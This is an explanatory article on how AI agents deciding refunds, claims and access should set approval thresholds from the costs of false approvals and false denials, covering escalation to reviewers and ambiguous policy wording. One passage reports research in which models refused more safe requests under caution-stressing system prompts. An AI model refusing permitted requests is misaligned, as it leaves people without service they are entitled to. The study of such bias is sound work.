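# How AI agents should weigh false approvals against false denials when a policy is unclear

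## Approvals, denials and unclear policies

Organisations increasingly let AI agents decide whether a customer gets a refund, an insurer pays a claim, an employee may open a file or a household receives a benefit. The agent works from a policy, and it can make the mistake of granting what the policy excludes or refusing what the policy allows. These mistakes hurt different people, and an agent that has to decide under doubt will lean towards one of them, even if nobody intended it to. An unclear policy makes the decision harder, because the agent can know everything about the case and still not know the answer.

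### The kettle

A shop might accept returns within 30 days if the goods are in "unused condition". A customer buys a kettle at the counter, boils it once to test it, finds it too loud, and asks the shop's returns agent for a refund. Amazon's *Return Policy* similarly allows most items to be returned within 30 days "as long as they are in original or unused condition". *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on unclear return rules, uses that wording as its first example of a policy with several valid readings.

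Because she bought the kettle at the counter, her case depends on the shop's own wording. British shops have no legal duty to take back goods just because the buyer has changed her mind, according to Citizens Advice's *Changing your mind about something you've bought*. For online sales in the EU, the European Commission (2014) advised that a buyer who has used a kitchen appliance can still withdraw from the sale and owes only the value the goods have lost, even though use "unavoidably leaves traces" and goes beyond the testing a shop would normally allow. The Commission replaced that guidance in December 2021, according to its *About the directive*. The rest of this example assumes the counter sale.

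The shop is the *operator*, the organisation that deploys the agent and gives it the policy to apply. The customer is the *applicant*, the person whose request the agent decides. A *false approval* grants a request that the policy excludes, and a *false denial* refuses one that it allows. Both are judged by the correct reading of the policy and the true facts, so an agent can make either error while reasoning sensibly from the information it has.

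Since the agent is seldom certain, it also needs an *approval threshold*, the lowest probability of qualifying at which it approves a request. With a threshold of 70%, it refunds a kettle that it thinks is 75% likely to qualify and refuses one at 65%. The threshold need not be set explicitly, because an agent that only ever approves or denies behaves as if it had one. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false approval and a false denial would each do.

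Shops can also give partial refunds. Amazon reduces refunds for items that come back used, damaged or incomplete, and its damage fee for "obvious signs of use" can reach 50% of the price. But a half refund for the kettle still wrongly denies half the price if the kettle fully qualifies, and wrongly approves half if the policy excludes it altogether.

### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the policy

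In the kettle refund case, the agent may not know whether the customer boiled the kettle once or has made tea with it for a month. This is *factual uncertainty*, which is doubt about what happened when the meaning of the policy is settled. Or it may be unclear whether one test boil counts as use. This is *policy ambiguity*, where the text allows more than one defensible reading and the readings lead to different decisions. A photograph of the heating element can help show how much the kettle was used, but not whether the policy counts a test boil as use.

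A single confidence figure doesn't show whether the doubt is about the facts or the policy's wording. Suppose the agent thinks it 80% likely that she boiled the kettle only once, and 60% likely that the policy, rightly read, permits a test. If a month of tea-making fails on any reading, the request has a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% chance of qualifying. Another request might also have a 48% chance when every fact is certain and all of the doubt is about the wording. More evidence about the kettle's use could improve the decision on the first request, but gathering it for the second would waste time because those facts are already certain.

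One way to isolate doubt about a policy's wording is to fix the facts and see whether people still disagree. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) use this idea to score policies in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They ask each member of a panel whether a policy permits a given case and, separately, whether it prohibits it, then average the two answers into a number between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (permitted). If x is the panel's mean, disagreement on the case is 4x(1 − x), which runs from 0 for full consensus to 1 for an even split. The policy's score is the average over many cases. For example, if ten shop clerks know that a customer boiled a kettle exactly once, and seven would refund it while three would refuse, the case scores 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84.

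The score splits exactly into indecision within each reader and disagreement between readers. Ten clerks who are each evenly split between refund and refusal produce the maximum of 1, and so do five who are sure of a refund and five who are sure of a refusal. The difference matters to the applicant, because in the second case her refund depends on which clerk is on shift, and no clerk she meets will seem unsure. Because the score depends on the panel and the cases, it can rank policies tested with the same panel and cases, but it can't measure how unclear a text is in absolute terms.

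An AI agent can hide this kind of doubt completely. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines "ambiguity collapse" as a language model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would ordinarily debate it. A customer who reads "your kettle is not in unused condition" cannot tell that the agent chose between meanings. Another agent might well have chosen differently. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave four models the same unclear return cases, all four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of them.

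### How a policy can be unclear

*Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2014) sorts unclear legal text into six types to help software engineers who have to turn law into code. Three of the six are kinds of double meaning, so four broad types are enough here.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. For example, "Fred is tall" is plainly false if Fred is five foot two, plainly true if he is seven foot, and arguable in between. "Unused condition" is also vague if it means free of visible wear. A faint water mark inside a kettle might pass and a crust of limescale would not, but the term sets no cutoff between them.

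A phrase has a double meaning when it can be read in separate senses, as "bank" can in "Melissa walked to the bank". "Unused condition" can describe the kettle's history (nobody has ever used it) or its state (it is as good as one that nobody has used). A single boil disqualifies the kettle under the first reading, however clean it is, but a kettle that the customer has dried and repacked may well qualify under the second. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a term can be ambiguous and vague at once, and that choosing one sense still leaves its boundary fuzzy. A shop that says it means the kettle's state still has to decide whether the water mark matters.

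The reference is unclear in "The boy told his father about the damage. He was very upset," because "he" could be the boy or his father. A returns policy might have the same problem: "Send the kettle back in its box, provided it is undamaged." A customer with an undamaged kettle and a torn box can return the kettle if "it" means the kettle, but not if "it" means the box.

Omission means that the text leaves out something the decision needs. Amazon tells customers not to put items from separate orders in the same return. Borkakoty and colleagues observe that the clause gives no consequence for doing so, which leaves an agent that receives such a parcel to choose between rejecting it, charging a fee and processing it as normal. The kettle clause also omits any rule about testing.

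These kinds overlap, and people do not identify them reliably. In the study by Massey and colleagues, 17 technologists and policy analysts on a graduate course spent 50 minutes looking for ambiguities in 104 lines of a US regulation on health records. They found 33 each on average, roughly one every three lines, but did not agree strongly on the number or type. Some unclear wording is deliberate. A lawyer may require "reasonable" encryption so that the rule still applies when algorithms change, and a shop may prefer to leave its staff some discretion. Much unclear wording is also harmless. A kettle with three months of limescale fails every reading of "unused condition", so the policy is clear enough to decide that case.

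### Counting the errors

Suppose the returns agent decides 1,000 requests, of which 900 qualify. It wrongly denies 45 and wrongly approves 20.

| | Request qualifies | Request does not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approves | 855 | 20 (false approvals) | 875 |
| Agent denies | 45 (false denials) | 80 | 125 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent denies 45 of the 900 qualifying requests, or 5%, but those 45 make up 36% of its 125 denials. The 5% matters to a customer with a sound claim who has not yet applied, and the 36% to one who has just been refused and is deciding whether to appeal. The agent also approves 20 of the 100 requests that do not qualify, but those 20 make up only 2.3% of its 875 approvals. A manager who checks approved refunds will therefore see few errors and think the agent is doing very well, even though it misses a fifth of the requests it should deny.

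Overall accuracy is the least helpful figure, because the agent gets 93.5% of cases right and an agent that approved everything would get 90%.

The share of denials that are wrong also depends on the mix of requests, even if the agent does not change. If the agent keeps its 5% and 20% error rates but only 500 of the 1,000 requests qualify, it makes 25 false denials among 425 denials, so about 6% of its denials are wrong instead of 36%. Of its 575 approvals, 100 are wrong, or about 17%. A percentage of wrong denials therefore means little without the number of qualifying and non-qualifying requests.

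The term "false positive" can refer to either error, because a "positive" is whatever a system is designed to detect. In fraud detection, a false positive is a false denial, such as blocking an honest customer. In an eligibility check, it is a false approval, such as paying somebody who does not qualify. Using the table above, a fraud team would report a false-positive rate of 5% (45 of 900) and an eligibility team would report 20% (20 of 100) for the same agent's decisions. An instruction to "minimise false positives" would lead the fraud team to approve more cases and the eligibility team to deny more.

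Research on language models has the same problem. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses "false alarm" to mean refusing a safe request. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean acting when one should not. The meanings of "approval" and "denial" do not reverse in this way.

### Moving the threshold or telling cases apart

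An operator who dislikes the numbers in the table can change the agent's threshold for approval or make the agent better at telling which requests qualify. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, treat these as separate ways to improve yes-or-no decisions in medicine and most other fields. However good the agent is, it needs a threshold as long as some doubt remains. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this point about algorithms that select air passengers for extra screening: however accurate the algorithm, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap, and any cut-off in the overlap trades one error for the other.

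Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, puts numbers on this. Imagine that the agent gives every request a score, and that the scores of qualifying and non-qualifying requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in units of that width (the standard deviation), is d′, the agent's power to discriminate. It can be worked out from two rates:

d′ = z(share of qualifying requests approved) − z(share of non-qualifying requests approved)

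The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the agent in the table, d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.20) = 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49. The middle two rows below keep d′ at that value and change only the threshold. The last row shows an agent that discriminates better.

| Agent | False denials (of 900) | False approvals (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, d′ = 2.49 | 45 | 20 |
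| Same d′, more lenient threshold | 18 | 33 |
| Same d′, stricter threshold | 103 | 10 |
| Better discrimination, d′ = 3.0 | 27 | 13 |

The lenient threshold wrongly refuses 27 fewer customers but grants 13 more undeserved refunds. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy doesn't measure. Both kinds of error fall only in the last row.

An accuracy score can also hide which of the two problems an agent has. Dong, Hu and colleagues describe two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, tested on when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on cases where the model should call the tool and cases where it shouldn't) is almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. On this benchmark, gemma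 should call the tool more often and Phi less often.

Operators can change an agent's instructions more easily than anything else about it, but doing so seems mostly to move the agent's threshold for refusing. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, which are the deployer's standing instructions. All 13 were more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. Their ability to tell safe from unsafe requests changed much less, and not consistently across models. When prompted to answer only where the evidence supported it, the models distinguished safe from unsafe requests slightly less well than when prompted to "answer directly" (a d′ of 2.25 against 2.46). These were safety tests, not refund requests, and the three most advanced models saw only 28 to 30 requests each, so the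 result may not fully apply to refunds. Still, a shop that adds "be careful with refunds" to its agent's prompt should probably expect more denials, both correct and incorrect.

Better discrimination has to come from another source. When the doubt is about facts, that source can be evidence, such as a photograph of the kettle or the date on the order. Training can also help. Dong, Hu and colleagues found that training models on correct answers made them better at telling when to act, though it also shifted their thresholds. This training doesn't work for an ambiguous clause, because there is no correct answer to train on until somebody decides whether a test boil counts as use.

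## From error costs to a decision threshold

If the operator can say how much harm each kind of error does, simple arithmetic gives the approval threshold that minimizes total harm over many requests.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a request qualifies, A the cost of one false approval and D the cost of one false denial. Correct decisions cost nothing. An approval is wrong with probability 1 − p, so approving costs (1 − p)A on average. A denial is wrong with probability p, so denying costs pD on average. Approving is cheaper when

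(1 − p)A < pD

Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + D), so the agent should approve when

p > A / (A + D)

Suppose the kettle costs $80, and a wrong refund loses the shop all of it. A wrong refusal does $240 of harm: the customer loses her $80, and the shop loses $160 through the complaint and the purchases she now makes elsewhere. The threshold is 80 / (80 + 240) = 0.25. Her request had a 48% chance of qualifying when the agent doubted both the facts and the wording. The agent should approve it, because approving costs 0.52 × $80 = $41.60 on average and denying costs 0.48 × $240 = $115.20. An agent that picked the likelier answer would refuse her. (This treats doubt about the wording as an ordinary probability, which is a simplification.)

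Suppose an employee asks an agent to open a payroll file. Opening it for the wrong person costs the firm $900 in clean-up, and wrongly refusing costs $100 in lost work. The threshold for approval is 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9, so the agent should refuse a request that is 75% likely to qualify, even though most such refusals will be mistaken.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for machine-learning systems. In one example, a bank rationally refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Elkan recommends training a system on the data as they come, then applying the costs to its probability estimates. A returns agent would therefore estimate how likely a request is to qualify and compare that estimate with a threshold the operator has fixed. This gives the operator more control over how cautious the agent is than telling it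 to be careful.

The rule also resolves the trade-off left open in the 1,000-request example (900 qualifying, 100 not). The bell-curve model gives the approval threshold equivalent to each setting, and the last row adds the best setting based on the kettle costs.

| Approval threshold | False denials | False approvals | Total cost if A = $80, D = $240 | Total cost if A = $900, D = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
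| 0.91 (stricter) | 103 | 10 | $25,520 | $19,300 |
| 0.77 (original) | 45 | 20 | $12,400 | $22,500 |
| 0.55 (more lenient) | 18 | 33 | $6,960 | $31,500 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 53 | $5,440 | $48,200 |

With the kettle costs, lowering the threshold from 0.77 to 0.25 approves 33 more undeserved refunds, prevents 40 wrong refusals, and cuts the total cost by more than half. With the payroll costs, the same change more than doubles the total.

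### Reading costs from a threshold

The threshold depends only on the *cost ratio*, which is the cost of one false approval divided by the cost of one false denial. Rearranging the formula gives the ratio that any threshold t implies:

A / D = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a false approval is nine times as bad as a false denial, and 0.25 implies that it is a third as bad. A manager who wants to be "99% sure" before paying a claim is treating a false approval as 99 times as bad as a false denial, a ratio she might not defend if asked. The same formula applies to an agent's *implicit threshold*, which is the threshold its decisions reveal, regardless of its instructions. The original agent in the table has an implicit threshold of 0.77, so it behaves as if a wrong refund were 3.3 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

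High stakes alone do not justify a high threshold. Kaplow (2012) makes this point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof*, a study of how much evidence courts should require. High stakes make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals worse, and if both harms grow by the same factor, the threshold stays the same.

The cost ratio can still change from one request to the next. In Elkan's version of the card example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. For a payment of x dollars, A is therefore x + 20 and D is 0.02x + 20. The bank should approve a $20 payment if it is at least 66% likely to be legitimate, but the threshold rises to 85% for a $100 payment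 and 96% for a $1,000 payment. A single threshold for all payments would be too strict for small ones or too lenient for large ones.

### Probabilities the agent can rely on

All this assumes *calibration*, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the requests to which the agent gives an 80% chance of qualifying should qualify. However, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, an estimate only needs to fall on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, an agent that confuses 60% with 90% still decides correctly, but confusing 15% with 35% would lead it to the wrong decision.

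An agent's probability estimates can become wrong when the mix of requests changes. Suppose an agent learned its probabilities when 90% of requests qualified, and the share has since fallen to 50%. The odds that a random request qualifies have dropped from 9:1 to 1:1, so the agent should divide its odds for every request by nine. A request it rates at 75% (odds of 3:1) then has odds of 1:3, or 25%. Elkan gives the general formula for this correction, which works if the qualifying and non-qualifying requests each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed.

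Unfamiliar cases are harder to correct for. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied a model that uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The model was right on 92.7% of days on the stretch of river it was built for. At ten other river stations it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, yet a rule that sent low-confidence days to an expert picked out only 8% to 36% of them. A returns agent that has only handled kettle returns could be just as confidently wrong about mattresses.

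### Adding a person to ask

The agent can also *escalate*, which means passing a case, or a question about the policy, to a person instead of deciding it. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right and that each escalation costs e, including the reviewer's time and the applicant's wait. Approving is cheaper than escalating when (1 − p)A < e, and denying is cheaper when pD < e. The agent should therefore

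- approve when p > 1 − e/A
- deny when p < e/D
- escalate in between.

For the kettle, with A = $80 and D = $240, the results are as follows.

| Cost of escalation | Deny below | Escalate between | Approve above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.85 | 0.85 |
| $48 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $60 | 0.25 | never | 0.25 |

If a review costs $60, the band shrinks to the original threshold of 0.25. Guessing is most expensive there because approving and denying each cost $60 on average, so the shop should never pay more than $60 for a review. In general, the limit is AD/(A + D).

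Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems. In that literature, "reject" means that the system makes no decision, not that it refuses an applicant. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis to a 1957 paper by Chow.

When review is an option, the size of the error costs matters as well as their ratio. If both errors cost ten times as much and a review still costs $12, the agent should approve only above 0.985, deny only below 0.005, and send everything in between to a reviewer. That range includes almost every doubtful case. Without a reviewer, the agent would still switch from denial to approval at 0.25.

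A single confidence threshold, such as "escalate if you are less than 90% sure", works only if the two errors cost the same. With a $12 review, the kettle agent should be 85% sure before it approves and 95% sure before it denies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) analyse the equal-cost case for language-model agents in *Act or Escalate?*. In their analysis, if an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should act when it is at least 75% sure. They also prove that a systematic bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost. With the same costs, an agent that overrates itself by ten points would act when its true chance of being right is only 65%, and the expected cost of acting is then 1.4 times the cost of escalating.

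The agent should also compare approving, denying and escalating all at once. Suppose a kettle request is 40% likely to qualify and a review costs $70. An agent that first picks the likelier answer will settle on denial, notice that denying costs $96 on average, and escalate for $70, even though approving would have cost only $48 on average.

In the main scenario for Yu and colleagues' river model, most of the saving came from adjusting the decision threshold, before any expert review. The illustrative error costs were 100 expert reviews for missing a day that is too warm and three for a false alarm. With the usual 50% threshold, the model's errors cost the equivalent of about 2.6 reviews a day. Adjusting the threshold to the error costs reduced this to 0.60. Chow's rule with a perfect reviewer reduced it to 0.42, while a more elaborate estimate of the model's error risk reduced it only to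 0.57.

### Reviewers who err and queues that fill

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability r, whether or not the request qualifies, an escalation costs e plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors:

e + (1 − r)[pD + (1 − p)A]

Comparing this with the costs of approving and denying gives new edges for the band:

- deny below [e + (1 − r)A] / [(1 − r)A + rD]
- approve above [rA − e] / [rA + (1 − r)D]

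Doctors face the same problem when they can treat a patient, send her home or order an imperfect test. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives equivalent formulas for the two thresholds, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits Pauker and Kassirer with splitting the single treatment threshold in two this way.

With a $12 review and a 90% accurate reviewer, the kettle agent should escalate when the probability that a request is valid is between 0.09 and 0.63, compared with 0.05 and 0.85 for a perfect reviewer. The upper limit falls much more than the lower limit rises because a reviewer might refuse a probably valid request, which is the $240 error. At 70% accuracy the range narrows to 0.19 to 0.34, and at 60% it disappears. If the review costs $48, even a 90% accurate reviewer is not worth asking.

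These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to whatever confused the agent. That assumption may well be false when a clause is unclear, since two clerks can disagree about a test boil while each feels certain.

A reviewer can make decisions worse. Yu and colleagues show that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases the model escalates. For their river model, this meant the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time. In simulations, a 95% accurate reviewer raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, while a 90% accurate one lowered it to 91.3%. With a 70% accurate reviewer, a rule designed for perfect review cost 1.99 a day. Adjusting the rule for the reviewer's true accuracy cut this to 1.56, but adjusting the model's cut-off and reviewing nothing cost only 0.60.

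Reviewers' time is also limited. Wang and Rachev (2026) argue in *Operating Imperfect AI* that the cost of an escalation includes the delay it causes for every case behind it. They call this delay cost the "shadow price" of capacity and prove that, in their model, it never falls as the backlog grows. Suppose a review costs the shop $12 when nobody is waiting. If a long queue adds $36 in delay costs for other customers, e rises to $48 and the escalation band shrinks from 0.05–0.85 to 0.20–0.40. The agent should then decide some cases that it would escalate if there were no queue.

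Many systems use fixed cut-offs instead. Lykouris and Weng (2024) criticise social media platforms for this in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, because the numbers of posts and available moderators fluctuate. They propose sending a post for review when the expected loss from deciding automatically exceeds the loss from added delay. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

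Congestion can also make reviewers less careful. In *Queue &amp; AI*'s (2026) model, a reviewer under pressure skips more of an AI system's drafts and spends less effort on the rest. If that lowers accuracy, r falls while e rises, and both changes narrow the band.

When review slots are limited, the shop should use them where they save the most money, not on the requests closest to 50%. At $12 a review, escalating a kettle request at 0.25 saves $48 on average, while escalating one at 0.50 saves only $28. But choosing the best requests to escalate can't make up for a serious shortage of reviewers. If 80 requests a day are too risky for the agent to decide and the reviewers can handle 60, the backlog grows by 20 a day. Wang and Rachev prove that when the need for review exceeds capacity in this way, no escalation policy can keep both the risk and the queue under control, so the operator has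 to hire reviewers or accept fewer requests.

### What belongs in A and D

Choosing A and D is the hard part. Elkan notes that costs can be non-monetary, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. The table lists the main costs for refunds, claims and benefits.

| | False approval (A) | False denial (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The payment, less anything the operator recovers | The payment that the applicant should have had |
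| Delay | Time spent investigating and reclaiming | Weeks without the money, access or treatment |
| Hardship | Debt, if the applicant must repay what she has spent | Missed rent or an untreated illness |
| Lost trust | Honest applicants resent visible abuse | The applicant leaves and warns others |
| Precedent | Others ask for the same exception | Staff and agents repeat the refusal |
| Reversibility | The chance that the operator cannot undo the approval | The chance that a later approval comes too late |
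| Appeal | Usually none, since the applicant has no reason to complain | The effort of appealing, and the share of people who never do |

These items depend on whose losses count. The $240 for a wrongly refused kettle includes $80 that the customer loses and the shop keeps. If the shop looked only at its own accounts, it would leave out her loss and count the $80 as a saving, so D would be $160 − $80 = $80 and the threshold would double to 0.5. If everyone's dollars counted equally, the $80 that an undeserved refund moves from the shop to the customer would not be a loss, so without side effects A would be zero and the agent should approve everything. These calculations don't determine who has the authority to choose between these views.

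Counting the same loss twice is a more common mistake. Elkan warns that every cost must be measured from the same baseline, and criticises a widely used set of German credit data for breaking this rule. Its cost table lists a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults and 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid. But a bank's cash position after a refusal is the same for both kinds of applicant, so the two refusals can't have different costs. This error makes the totals wrong but leaves the threshold at 5/6, or 0.83. If the bank also credited itself with 1 for each repaid loan, while still charging itself 1 for each good customer it refused, it would count the same profit twice. D would become 2, and the threshold would fall to 0.71.

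The effect of a precedent is also easy to count twice. An agent that refunds one used kettle will probably refund the next hundred. If the shop already counts each of those refunds as a separate decision, A should include only the precedent's effect on other people's behaviour.

### When one error is easy to undo

The agent should be more willing to risk an error that is easy to correct. Suppose every wrongly refused kettle customer appeals and wins, and the whole episode does $20 of harm. D then falls from $240 to $20 and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 80/100 = 0.8, so the shop can be stricter.

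But people often don't appeal. If only a quarter of wrongly refused customers do, D is 0.25 × $20 + 0.75 × $240 = $185 and the threshold is 0.30, barely higher than with no appeals. An operator that cites its appeals process as a reason for strictness needs to know what share of wrongly refused customers use it.

Recovering money lowers the threshold instead. If the shop can reverse three-quarters of its wrong refunds at a cost of $10 each, and loses the full $80 on the rest, A falls to $27.50 and the threshold to 0.10. This is a good argument for paying first and checking later, at least when repayment causes no hardship. A household that has already spent a benefit payment on food may suffer more from repaying it than the operator gains.

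Some errors can't be undone. The firm can withdraw an employee's access to the payroll file, but it can't make her forget what she read. Courts take this into account. Kaplow notes that a US court deciding on a permanent injunction, an order that forbids some future conduct, asks whether the person seeking it has suffered harm that money can't repair and compares the hardships on the two sides.

### Costs that resist a common scale

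A shop can put a price on a refund, but an insurer may find it impossible, or wrong, to put one on the pain of a patient waiting for treatment. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) notes that some consequences of a wrong medical test, such as anxiety and pain, "resist precise cost quantification". Doctors instead set a minimum accuracy for either the sick or the healthy and then maximise accuracy for the other group, which is known as the Neyman–Pearson approach. A shop using this approach might let its agent approve at most 10% of non-qualifying requests and have it minimise false denials within that cap.

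The cap implies how much worse a false approval is than a false denial, even if nobody states it. For the agent in the 1,000-request example, a 10% cap leads to the strictest row of the table, where the threshold of 0.91 implies that a false approval is about ten times as bad. If only half of the requests qualified, the same cap would put the threshold at about 0.52 and the implied ratio at 1.1, even though the harm done by each error would be the same.

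Caps are also hard to keep. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that an error rate tuned to the cap on sample data has a substantial chance of exceeding it in use. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 randomly chosen non-qualifying requests and picks the threshold that lets exactly ten through. The true rate then has about a 58% chance of being above 10%. To be at least 95% confident of respecting the cap, the shop would have to pick a threshold that lets through no more than four of the 100.

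A cap makes sense if a law or contract imposes one, or if people can agree on a limit but not on how to weigh the errors. In other cases, an operator who can't decide how to weigh them can start from a threshold t that seems reasonable, work out the relative weight it implies, t/(1 − t), and ask whether anyone would defend it. The agent makes this trade-off with every decision, even if the operator never chooses the weights.

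### Applicants who respond to the threshold

The formula assumes that the shop's policy doesn't affect which refund requests come in. But if people learn that the shop refunds any kettle with a 25% chance of qualifying, some may buy one for a weekend party and return it on Monday.

Kaplow builds a theory of legal proof around this kind of response. Making it easier to hold people liable deters harmful acts, but it also "chills" harmless ones, since people avoid conduct that a court might mistake for wrongdoing. The best standard of proof depends on how many people of each kind change their behaviour, and has little to do with how likely the person in court is to have done wrong. For decisions that mainly control what happens next, such as granting licences and permits, Kaplow recommends weighing harms and benefits by their probabilities, as a doctor does and as the threshold formula does.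 Many decisions also influence what people do beforehand, and for these Kaplow adds the two kinds of effect together. In a footnote, Kaplow extends the analysis to disability benefits, where some of the effects are reversed. A lenient approval threshold attracts people who don't qualify, and a strict one discourages people who do.

The effect can be large. Suppose that lowering the threshold to 0.25 triples the number of non-qualifying requests, from 100 to 300. If the agent keeps its old probability estimates, it approves 160 of them and its errors cost $14,000. If it adjusts its estimates to the new mix of requests, its errors cost $12,240. That is still more than twice the $5,440 in the table, and almost as much as the $12,400 that the original agent's errors cost before anyone adapted.

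An operator can allow for this by raising A. If every two undeserved refunds prompt one more on average, A rises from $80 to $120 and the threshold becomes 0.33. But nobody knows the right figure until applicants have had time to respond. The effect is probably small for people who bought a noisy kettle, and much larger for organised fraudsters who submit hundreds of claims to learn which ones succeed.

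The opposite response is easier to miss because people who have given up on applying never show up as false denials. A strict agent's record can therefore improve because qualifying applicants have stopped trying. Kaplow finds a similar paradox in the courts, where demanding stronger proof can increase the number of people wrongly held liable, because more people then engage in the harmless conduct that sometimes brings them before a judge.

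### Who bears the errors

Minimising the total cost does not determine how the errors are spread among customers. The original agent wrongly denies 45 of 900 qualifying requests, at a total cost of $10,800. Those denials might fall evenly, giving every qualifying customer a 5% risk. Or 30 of them could fall on the 100 customers who paid cash and kept no receipt, giving those customers a 30% risk and the other 800 a risk of about 2%. Both patterns have the same total cost and the same cost-minimising threshold. The second arises, even if nobody intends it, whenever some people find it harder to prove their case, because the agent gives them a lower probability of qualifying even when they do qualify.

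Setting D according to the harm to the person concerned solves part of the problem. If losing a payment does three times as much damage to a poor household as to a rich one, D should be three times as large for the poor household. With D = $720 and A still $80, the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Weighting by harm does not help when a group suffers the same harm more often. The cash customers lose no more from each refusal than anyone else, so the weighting does not change their 30% risk.

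For customers without receipts, the operator needs an additional rule, such as a maximum false-denial rate for every group, and can then choose the cheapest policy that satisfies it. Accepting other evidence, such as the serial number on the kettle, would be better still, because it would reduce false denials for these customers without approving more requests that don't qualify. Both remedies cost the shop money, while the harm of doing nothing falls mostly on the customers, so an operator that sets A and D by itself has a reason to make D too small.

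## When the doubt is about what the policy means

The threshold formula requires a probability that the request qualifies. When the doubt is about facts, that probability refers to whether something happened in the customer's kitchen. An agent that is unsure what the policy's wording means can still write down 60%, but it is harder to say what it is 60% sure of. Legal philosophers have argued about a very similar question for decades, because judges also have to decide cases that a law's wording leaves open.

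### What the 60% refers to

One view is that the policy has a right reading and the agent is unsure which it is. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, defended this view for law. In his example, a statute makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. Few of the legislators had thought about Sunday contracts when they voted, and they are now evenly divided on whether the statute covers them. Many lawyers would conclude that the question has no right answer because "sacrilegious" is vague. Dworkin replies that a statute's effect depends on how judges ought to read vague statutes as well as on what its words mean, and that this may settle the case.

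On Dworkin's account, a claim about the law is true if the best justification of the settled law supports that claim more than its opposite. One justification is better than another if it fits more of the settled law or, when they fit equally well, if it is morally better. A returns agent could apply this test to the rest of the shop's policy. If the shop takes back shoes that customers have tried on at home and headphones they have listened to once, the principle that customers may try things out fits those rules better than the principle that they may not. The 60% is then the agent's *credence*, or degree of belief, that the better-justified reading permits a test.

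A short policy gives this method little evidence to use. Dworkin imagines a group of readers debating facts about David Copperfield that Dickens never stated. The novel contains enough evidence about David's character for them to argue sensibly about whether he had an affair with his friend Steerforth, but none about his blood type. Ties become rarer as the material gets richer, and Dworkin thinks they are extremely rare in American and British law. A returns policy may fit on one page, so Dworkin's argument gives less reason to think that the kettle question has an answer. Even if it does, nobody can observe the answer directly to check whether the agent's credences are calibrated.

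Another view is that the agent should predict a ruling. The 60% is then the chance that the policy's author, or the reviewer who would handle the case, would allow one test. This resembles one of the three accounts of legal meaning that Slattery describes in *Three Concepts of Law*, in which the law means what its authors conveyed. The best argument for prediction is that the shop can check the agent's calibration against managers' rulings. Prediction also suits an agent that is trying to apply the policy of the person it works for.

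It is hard to choose whose answer to predict. If seven of ten clerks would refund the kettle, 70% is a good forecast of what a randomly chosen clerk would do, but it mostly reflects the customer's luck in which clerk they get. The policy's author might also answer carelessly, and if the right reading is whatever she says, she can't misread her own policy. It is better to predict what she would say after thinking about the case with the rest of the policy in front of her, though that is harder to observe and partly returns to Dworkin's approach.

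A third possibility is that there is no answer yet, and whoever decides the case makes one. Hart (1961) makes the classic argument for this in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart says such rules have an "open texture" that better drafting cannot remove. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they have no settled aim for those they didn't foresee. Those who banned cars preferred quiet to driving, but they had not decided whether to give up a little quiet so that children could ride in electric toy cars. An official who has to decide about the toy car therefore makes "a choice between open alternatives".

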